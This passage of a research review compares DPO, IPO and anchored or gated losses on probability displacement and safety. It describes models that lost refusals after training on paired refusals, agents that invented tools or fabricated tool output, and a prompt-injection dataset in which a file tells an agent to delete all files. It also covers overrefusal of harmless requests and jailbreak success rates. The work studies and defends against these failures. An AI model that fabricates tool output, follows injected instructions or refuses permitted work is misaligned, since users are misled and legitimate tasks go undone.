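BDPO scored highest in every column, but the ranking of the other losses varied. DPOP beat DPO with the small model but scored slightly below it with the larger one. Adding the NLL term raised scores on IFEval and lowered them on GSM8K. SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, scored 25.71 on IFEval with the small model, close to DPO's score.

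These differences may be partly chance, because Cho and colleagues ran each setting only once. Under strict grading, the 7B model trained with BDPO followed every instruction on 14 more of IFEval's 541 prompts than the one trained with DPO. Under more lenient grading, the difference was only 4 prompts. The sampling error of one such score is about two percentage points, or 11 prompts. Cho and colleagues also reported each loss at its best combination of learning rate and number of epochs. That is fairer than using one setting for all the losses, but it inflates the scores if they used the same test to pick the settings.

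### Chosen, rejected and unrelated text

Mouiche and Bahi measured more of the output distribution. They fine-tuned Pythia-410M, then trained it on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and compared its log-probabilities with those from before training on the pairs. Their figure for the chosen response is an average that includes variants such as paraphrases. The unrelated texts include answers to other prompts, human-written sentences and scrambled words. The table gives average changes in log-probability, in nats.

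| Loss | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token level | 8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Under DPO, the unrelated texts lost even more probability than the rejected responses, although the loss didn't directly penalize them in any pair. The log-probability of the model's most likely tokens rose by 5.85 nats. Squeezing predicts this pattern. The last column shows how far the side effects spread, but it doesn't measure quality, because a model has no need to keep scrambled words likely.

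IPO and sequence-level Gate-DPO ended with exactly the same margin, so the margin alone doesn't distinguish them. IPO slightly lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of unrelated text by almost 8 nats. Gate-DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen responses and left that of unrelated text almost unchanged.

IPO's margin also ended well above the 5-nat target that its settings imply. Its loss pulls the margin back toward that target only on the training pairs, and this average comes from a separate evaluation set. Cal-DPO raised the chosen response's log-probability by only 1 nat of the intended 5 and lowered the rejected response's by nearly 7, so most of its margin still came from the rejected response.

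DPO also trained to a much wider margin than most of the other losses, which may explain part of the damage. If the chosen response had fallen in proportion to the margin, it would have fallen by about 7 nats under DPO by the time the margin reached 8.48. That would still be much worse than the 1-nat fall under IPO, but the fall may not be proportional to the margin. Comparing the losses at equal margins during training would settle how much of the damage the wider margin explains.

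The exact numbers also vary between sets of tests. In a later set on the same model, with the same stated amount of training, DPO lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 4.84 nats instead of 11.90, and sequence-level Gate-DPO raised it by 3.50 instead of 1.17. The direction of each change was the same in both sets, but Cal-DPO and the two versions of Gate-DPO differ by at most 0.3 nats on the chosen response, which is too little to rank them.

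### Do the larger models agree?

Mouiche and Bahi also trained Qwen-0.5B, Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B. On the Anthropic data, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 6.24 nats for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised it by 1.13 nats for LLaMA-7B. Gate-DPO raised it in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

For IPO, Cal-DPO and DPO-Shift, the results for the larger models cover only the rejected responses. The table gives the average change in nats.

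| Loss | Qwen1.5-7B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −10.45 | −0.88 |
| DPO-Shift | −9.20 | −0.80 |
| IPO | −2.16 | −0.64 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence level | −1.58 | −0.41 |
| Cal-DPO | −1.07 | −0.43 |

In the larger models, the losses rank in nearly the same order as in Pythia-410M by how far they push down the rejected response. We can't tell from these results whether IPO or Cal-DPO protects the chosen response or unrelated text at this scale. LLaMA-7B provides especially little evidence because its probabilities barely moved under any of the losses, and its margin under DPO grew by less than 1 nat.

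The two 7B models may differ because the same learning rate and number of pairs can train one model much more than another. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. DPO also lowered the probability of the chosen response in the Mistral-7B experiment.

Mouiche and Bahi also used GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 to pick whichever of two responses was closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated model beat the ungated one in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. Each comparison used the same 30 prompts, so the 32 results are far from independent. The responses were also often poor. When prompted to describe the sea, the DPO model repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. GPT-5.4 still picked that response over the gated model's, which was about 3D modeling.

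### The same losses across many settings

When losses are compared at only one β, one can look better than another just because it trains the model less. The 2024 paper on scaling laws by Rafailov and colleagues is older and covers only DPO, IPO and the hinge loss, but it handles this problem better than the other two studies. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs and seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset. Plotting the win rate against the KL divergence shows how good the models were at a given distance from the reference model.

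For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the divergence and then fell. A curve from earlier work on reinforcement learning fitted the results well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$, and training past that point makes the summaries worse. With small values of β, which allow larger divergences, most models did best after only a quarter of an epoch.

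DPO and the hinge loss performed about equally well. IPO had lower divergences at the same β and was less prone to this decline. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, while the 1B model deteriorated almost immediately under all three losses.

The similarity between DPO and the hinge is surprising, because in this paper the hinge and IPO both stop raising the margin at 1/β. A plausible explanation is that only IPO lowers a margin again when training on other pairs has raised it past that point. If so, this correction helps keep the model as a whole near the reference model, even though it can do harm on a single pair. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

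Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training statistics predict quality. For DPO and the hinge, the share of pairs with a positive margin had little or no relationship with the win rate. For IPO the relationship was weak, and it appeared only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss predicted the win rate no better. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest preference loss may therefore pick one that is much worse than an earlier checkpoint.

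### Why the rankings differ

All three groups agree that plain DPO can move a model too far, but they tuned the losses differently. Cho and colleagues chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each loss. Mouiche and Bahi used the same learning rate and β for every loss, which favors losses that move the model less. Rafailov and colleagues varied β widely but kept the learning rate fixed. Their IPO target was also twice Mouiche and Bahi's at the same β.

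The same loss can also have different effects on different data. Adding an NLL term to DPO clearly improved math accuracy for Pang and colleagues' 70B model but slightly lowered it for Cho and colleagues' 0.5B model. Pang and colleagues trained their model to imitate correct solutions it had written itself, while Cho and colleagues used a public dataset. Cho and colleagues' term was also far stronger if their code sums it over tokens, as their formula does, because Pang and colleagues averaged theirs.

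How the losses compare also depends on the benchmark. In Afanasyev and Iov's comparison on UltraFeedback, SLIME beat DPO for Llama3.2-3B on MT-Bench (5.49 to 4.92), but DPO beat SLIME on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts (11.1 to 9.7). For Gemma3-4B, SimPO raised the MT-Bench score from 4.71 to 5.03 but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 7.6 to 0.7.

Protecting the chosen response doesn't always improve the model's output either. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* introduces SquaredPO, which divides β for each response by the ratio of that response's current probability to its probability under the reference model. At β = 0.1, if the chosen response's probability doesn't change, the loss practically stops pushing the rejected response down once its log-probability has fallen by about four nats. In tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries,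 SquaredPO reduced displacement, but the paper describes its performance only as competitive with DPO's. This fits Rafailov and colleagues' finding that chosen responses can lose some probability while summaries improve.

### How improbable were the rejected responses?

None of these studies used rejected responses comparable to the database response, which averages −5 nats per token. In Cho and colleagues' toy task, the network started with random weights and had four options, so it probably gave each rejected response about a 25% chance at first. In the language-model experiments, the responses came from other models or people, but fine-tuning had already brought the trained model closer to the data. As a rough guide to how improbable UltraFeedback's rejected responses are, Shen and colleagues measured an average of −1.93 nats per token under Mistral 7B Instruct. Rafailov and colleagues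 did not measure how probable the rejected summaries were.

For Mouiche and Bahi's data, we can estimate the probability of the rejected responses from the gate. Early in training, the median value of the sequence-level gate in Pythia-410M was about 70–80%. Solving the gate's formula for these values gives a geometric mean token probability of 0.117 to 0.128, or about −2.1 nats per token. Over the whole training run, the gate was 62–68% open on average, so the improvement over DPO came from weakening the push on the rejected responses by about a third. For the database response, the gate would remove more than 99% of the push, which is far outside the range the experiment tested.

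There appears to be no published comparison of these losses that varies the probability of the rejected response while keeping the rest of the pair the same. The closest is a further test by Mouiche and Bahi, who repeated Ren and Sutherland's remedy of making rejected responses more probable through extra fine-tuning before preference training. With DPO, this reduced the fall in the log-probability of unrelated text from 27.55 to 20.27 nats, but the log-probability of chosen responses still fell by 12.20 nats. Ren and Sutherland had found a clearer benefit with larger models.

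After the extra fine-tuning, training with the token-level gate raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by 1.15 nats, while the sequence-level gate lowered it by 5.42 and lowered that of unrelated text by 11.57. Mouiche and Bahi had reduced the sequence-level gate's threshold from 0.10 to 0.03 for this test, and the gate barely activated. The result shows how much the method depends on its threshold, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rejected response's probability, because the threshold and the starting model changed together.

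## Which losses kept models behaving safely?

In published safety experiments, the choice of training pairs has mattered more than the choice between DPO and IPO. Both losses made chat models refuse fewer harmful requests when most pairs contained two similar refusals, and both made a model much safer when it trained on fresh samples of its own answers. An anchor on the chosen response prevented the damage from similar refusals, but removing most of those pairs worked better. Among the studies of tool-using agents below, all those that trained on fixed preference pairs used DPO, so we can't tell from them whether another loss would be safer.

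### How training on refusals led models to comply

Razin and colleagues tested DPO on a task where unsafe behavior is easy to count. They took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and set aside 15% for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to harmful answers. If both responses were of the same type, a general reward model chose between them. Each model then trained on its own pairs for one epoch, or about a dozen updates, with β = 0.1.

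Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. One request was for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused to write such an email in the chosen response and refused to help with a pyramid scheme in the rejected one. The difference has no bearing on safety, but DPO initially gives this pair the same weight as any other, and Llama wrote the email after training.

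DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the test requests fell by similar amounts. These drops resemble the result of the one-token experiments, in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. They weren't the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

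In the disk example, the equivalent would be a pair of responses that both ask before deleting anything, where a rater slightly prefers one wording. Training on enough of these pairs could teach the agent to delete files without asking, even if the dataset contained no disastrous deletions.

### What IPO, an anchor and different pairs changed

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO and tried three remedies with each loss. The first added an NLL term for the chosen response. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, written by various other models and labeled by human raters. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The table gives the average change in the chosen response's log-probability, in nats, over three runs.

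| Training | DPO, Gemma | DPO, Llama | IPO, Gemma | IPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| Original pairs with NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

IPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses more than DPO did in both models, although the Llama runs varied so much that the difference there could be chance. Refusal rates also dropped under IPO. The experiment used τ = 0.01, which sets a target margin of 50 nats. A smaller target might have stopped training before the damage, but the experiment didn't include one.

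The NLL term made the log-probability of the chosen responses rise instead of fall and, with DPO, prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues tried several values of the term's weight, α, and kept the one that gave the most refusals on the training requests. With DPO, the best weight was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. With IPO it was 1,000 for both, because IPO's loss is on a much larger scale. If the term sums over tokens, these weights are fairly strong: 2 times the preference loss's starting weight on the chosen response for Llama with DPO, 20 times for Gemma with DPO, and 10 times for both with IPO. At α = 0.1, the term's floor would have allowed an average fall of about 7 nats, but the log-probability of Llama's chosen responses rose by 29. As in the math experiments by Pang and colleagues, the term's steady upward push seems to have mattered more than its floor.

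Filtering raised refusal rates by more than the NLL term did, even though the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 28 to 46 nats. In Gemma, it fell by 59 nats in the DPO run that made the model less safe and by 46 in the one that made it safer. With the NLL term it rose by 20, but the model refused less often than after filtering. Selecting the run with the highest chosen log-probability would therefore have missed the safest model.

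The anchor may have done less well because some of the chosen responses were harmful. Llama's refusal rate before training was 74.4%. Suppose refusals made up the same share of the responses in its pairs. If at least 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, then at most 9% contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, and at least 21% consisted of two harmful answers. In those pairs, the NLL term trains the model to give the better of the two harmful answers. DPOP and BDPO would also protect that answer, because anchors protect the chosen response whether or not it is safe.

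### Contrast or origin?

The gold pairs were off-policy because they came from other models, yet they caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. The harmful pairs were on-policy. If off-policy data were the main cause of the damage, we would expect the opposite, but two things complicate the comparison.

First, the learning rate for the gold pairs was five times lower than for the original pairs. Razin and colleagues chose from five rates, using the highest at which the loss ended below its starting value. By this criterion, the rate that worked for the original pairs was too high for the gold pairs, so the gold pairs were harder to train on. The lower rate may also have protected the chosen responses.

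Second, every gold pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer. The filtered pairs help separate the effect of this contrast from the effect of where the responses came from, because the model itself generated them and they still raised refusal rates at the higher learning rate. The CHES filter mostly removed pairs with two responses of the same type. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two harmful answers, refusal rates fell as much as with the full dataset.

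Filtering also shortened training. Five percent of the training data is about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but above that, refusal rates dropped again. Training on a random subset of the same size would separate the effect of better pairs from the effect of fewer updates.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives further evidence that contrast within pairs helps, using a dataset that labels every response as safe or unsafe. After DPO, a model fine-tuned on general instructions produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised that rate considerably. It also helped to bring the model and the data closer together, either by fine-tuning the model on the preference dataset before DPO or by having the model generate new responses for a reward model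 to label. Repeated rounds of generating and labeling made DPO about as safe as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method.

These results are encouraging for a pair that contrasts asking about log files with wiping a database, since the two responses differ in the way that matters. But the rejected answers in the gold pairs showed behavior the models really had. Llama complied with about a quarter of the unsafe requests before training, so making harmful answers less likely addressed an existing problem, which an agent that never wipes databases doesn't have.

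### Safe responses from other models

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied where safety pairs should come from. They fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mix of general and safety data. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1 on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the responses. To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful if the answer got a 5. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

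| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Model's own | 57 | 31–69 |
| Larger model's | Model's own | 55 | 33–69 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54 | 30–66 |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28 | 3–45 |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Other response in the dataset | 26 | 4–41 |
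| Best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same pool | 22 | 4–39 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14 | 1–29 |

Models trained entirely on their own responses were the safest in all six cases. The attack rate was almost four times as high when a stronger model or the original dataset supplied the chosen response and the model itself supplied the rejected one. In a similar comparison on general preference data, the source of the responses barely affected average scores on five standard benchmarks, so a developer wouldn't have noticed the problem from those benchmarks.

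Which source of responses ranks safest depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked stock refusal phrases. On this measure, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against models trained on their own responses and 36% of the time against those trained on the best and worst of eleven models' responses. The phrase count is crude, though. For one Mistral model it gave an attack success rate of 89%, while GPT-4o rated only 3% of the answers as fully harmful. The three sources that paired a chosen response from elsewhere with the model's own rejected response did worst on both measures.

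This is the reverse of the disk example, where the rejected response is the foreign one. Here DPO pushed down responses the model really gives, so a low probability of the rejected response can't explain the poor results. Foreign text alone can't explain them either, since training worked much better on pairs in which both responses came from the dataset. However, the models had already been fine-tuned on samples from that dataset, so its responses may not have been very unfamiliar.

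Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to pairing responses that are too easy to tell apart. A simple linear classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from a model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs dropped close to zero within a few steps. They argue that the model learned to recognize the style of the chosen responses and didn't need to learn what made them safe. The classifier separated a model's own best and worst responses less accurately, and the loss on these pairs fell slowly. Attack rates were lowest at moderate levels of separability. When the two responses were almost indistinguishable, the preference probably carried too little information about safety.

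However, they could not identify the shortcut. For pairs of human-preferred and self-generated responses, they tried matching the lengths, removing stray formatting and matching how relevant the responses were to the prompt. The attack rate was 51% without any changes, 49% with matched lengths, 60% with stray formatting removed and 53% with matched relevance. With 100 requests, the sampling error is about five percentage points, so none of the changes clearly helped.

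The way responses were labeled could also explain the difference. In the three worst sources, a response was rejected simply because the model had written it. The models had already trained on safety data, so some of those rejected responses were probably good refusals. In those pairs, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The four better sources used human labels or a reward model to decide which response was worse. The results therefore don't show how much of the damage came from style and how much from rejecting safe responses.

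### Would a cap or an anchor prevent a shortcut?

Wang and colleagues tested only DPO, so the effects of the other losses can only be inferred from their formulas. A cap on the margin limits how far a model can exaggerate a shortcut, such as a change in style, but doesn't ensure that it learns the intended lesson about safety. If both responses in a pair have 100 tokens, a style change worth 0.05 nats per token would produce a 5-nat margin, which is IPO's whole target at τ = 0.1. The loss on the pair would then be zero, and the model would get no further signal from it about safety. DPO would still give the pair 76% of its starting weight at that margin, so the model could go on to learn something else from it, but could also exaggerate the style much further.

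An anchor has a better chance of helping because it trains on the chosen response whether or not the pair is easy to separate. If GPT-4o refuses a harmful request, the NLL term makes both that refusal and its style more likely. This fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' finding that when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch, fine-tuning helped and DPO did harm.

Training a model to imitate refusals it would be unlikely to write can also cause problems. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a small language model, compares human-written refusals with ones the model generated itself. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects. The human-written refusals were the chosen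 responses, so anchoring the model to them more strongly would probably have made the problem worse.

Both kinds of shortcut are possible in the disk example. If a developer writes all the disasters by hand and uses the agent's own words for the safe responses, the agent can lower the loss by avoiding the developer's style. The developer can check for this before training by removing the destructive commands and fitting a linear classifier to the two sets of responses. If the classifier still tells them apart easily, the agent will learn more from the pairs than the difference between asking and destroying. Making each disaster a small edit of the agent's own response removes most of these extra differences, but it can raise the CHES score.

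### DPO and IPO on the model's own answers

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses in a setting that avoids most of these problems. An attacker model rewrites harmful requests to look harmless and harmless ones to look harmful. A defender model gives two responses to each rewritten request, and a judge picks the better one. If the request is harmful, the judge prefers a response that offers safe, related information instead. If it is harmless, the judge prefers the more helpful response. Both models keep training on newly generated pairs.

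The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on three collections of adversarial prompts. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that here used a numerical score for each response.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| IPO | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
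| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| DPO, sampling only from the latest model | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| DPO, scoring responses separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |

DPO and IPO differed by less than three percentage points on every test. Changes to the data mattered much more. In the main DPO and IPO runs, the responses came from a moving average of the model's recent versions, so they were slightly off-policy. Sampling only from the latest version raised DPO's attack rates by 15 to 41 points. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the averaging smooths out abrupt changes in the model and makes training more stable. Scoring the two responses separately, instead of comparing them directly, also made the model less safe.

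The near tie is weak evidence about how the losses compare on rejected responses the model would be very unlikely to produce. Every rejected response came from a recent version of the defender, and training moved on to new pairs at each step, so training with either loss widened the margin on any one pair only briefly. IPO's target margin may matter more when a model trains on a small, fixed set of handwritten pairs for several epochs.

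As the models became safer, they also complied with fewer harmless requests, and the size of the drop depended on the model. Qwen complied with 100% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak before training, 94.4% after DPO and 91.6% after IPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered this figure from 98.8% to 69.9%. A safety test that counts only harmful answers would not detect this drop.

### Agents that call tools

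A chatbot can respond well to a harmful request by refusing, but an agent asked to clear a full disk has a legitimate request to carry out, so Plaut scored agents separately for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Refusing outright typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. Explaining what is unclear and offering the user options scores 3 and 2. Using tools to find a safe approach and then acting scores 3 on both, which is possible for many tasks. With the full disk, for example, the agent might check which logs are old and unused and delete only those.

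The four models started with safety scores between 1.4 and 1.7, according to one of the two evaluator models. For DPO, Plaut used only pairs of trajectories whose scores differed by at least 2 points. This excluded near-ties like the paired refusals that made Llama and Gemma less safe. Plaut trained the models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, using the evaluator that hadn't labeled the training data.

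In one task, a user asked to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but didn't say by how much. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order. After safety training, it tried to look up the patient's record and asked the user to confirm the dose. A developer would want the same kind of change in the disk example.

The models also kept 84% of the safety they had gained, relative to training on helpfulness alone, after a second round of DPO trained them for helpfulness. But safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across all the training setups. Even training on pairs chosen for both scores didn't produce agents that did well on both, although the dataset contained trajectories that did. This may be partly because there were fewer pairs chosen this way.

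The rejected trajectories came mostly from other models, but their behavior wasn't far off-policy. The trained models also tended to act too soon, even if the wording was unfamiliar to them. This may be why the pairs worked for Mistral NeMo too. Their success doesn't show that an agent would learn equally well from disasters it never causes.

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used DPO to address a different failure. They had found that training a Qwen 2.5 7B agent to reason about tool use made it invent tools. When it had no suitable tool, the agent made one up or misused an unrelated one in at least 90% of cases. In the preference pairs for these situations, the chosen response admits that the tool is missing, and the rejected one fabricates a tool and its output. To keep the agent from becoming passive, other pairs covered situations where the right tool was available,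 with a chosen response that uses the tool and a rejected one that avoids the task.

The table gives the share of responses that invented or misused tools, in percent, and the agent's score on ordinary tool tasks.

| Model | No tool available | Only an unrelated tool | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After reasoning training | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
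| With a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

DPO worked far better than telling the agent not to use tools it didn't have, but it removed about half of the task-score gain from reasoning training. The two kinds of preference pairs probably differed in how often the agent would have produced the rejected response. The agent normally invented tools, so the pairs against doing so corrected something it actually did. Because it used tools so eagerly, it probably rarely avoided a task when it had the right tool, so the pairs against passivity made already rare responses less likely. The task score still fell, and Yin and colleagues didn't test the two kinds separately, so it isn't clear whether the pairs against passivity limited the loss, had no effect or added to it.

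*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a case closer to the wiped database. It applied DPO with β = 0.1 to 30,000 examples that teach agents to ignore instructions hidden in the material they read. In one example, the user asks an agent to list the contents of a file, and the file contains an instruction to delete all files. The chosen response declines to follow instructions from the file, while the rejected responses in the dataset carry out such attacks. The model learned to prefer refusing when content looked like an attack, but it also began to refuse harmless content with similar surface features. This resembles the shortcut that Wang and colleagues proposed, except that the misleading clue is in the prompt. In the disk example, the risk is that the agent would refuse to touch any file with "delete" in its name.

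Capping the margin wouldn't remove that clue, and an anchor on the refusal could strengthen it. A more direct fix would be to add harmless prompts that have the same surface features but whose chosen response completes the task. The agent would then have to learn to tell whether a destructive instruction comes from the user or from a file.

Developers can also produce realistic rejected actions in bulk. *SaFeR-ToolKit* first created 3,000 flawed responses by prompting for specific kinds of error, then used a separate model to generate more. In one kind of error, the response calls a tool whose content doesn't match the analysis its name describes.

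The reinforcement learning method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* avoids rejected responses that the agent would never produce, because it compares several complete trajectories the agent itself generated for the same task. Like Lee and colleagues' method, it therefore mainly corrects mistakes that the agent actually makes. The judge can prefer an agent that refuses at the start to one that follows a hidden instruction, opens a sensitive page and only then stops. A single numerical score often doesn't capture this difference because both trajectories end safely.

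No published study on agents or chat data appears to vary both the loss and the probability of the rejected response. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) applied DPO, IPO, the hinge relative to the reference model and several other losses to safety data, but it used only one kind of data, so it can't show which loss works best with far off-policy responses. Plaut's tasks would suit a test that varies both. One set of pairs could use unsafe trajectories from the agent itself and another handwritten disasters, with the same chosen trajectories in both. Training on each set with DPO, a capped loss, an anchored loss and a gated loss would show how often each agent takes the milder unsafe action and how much useful work it still does.
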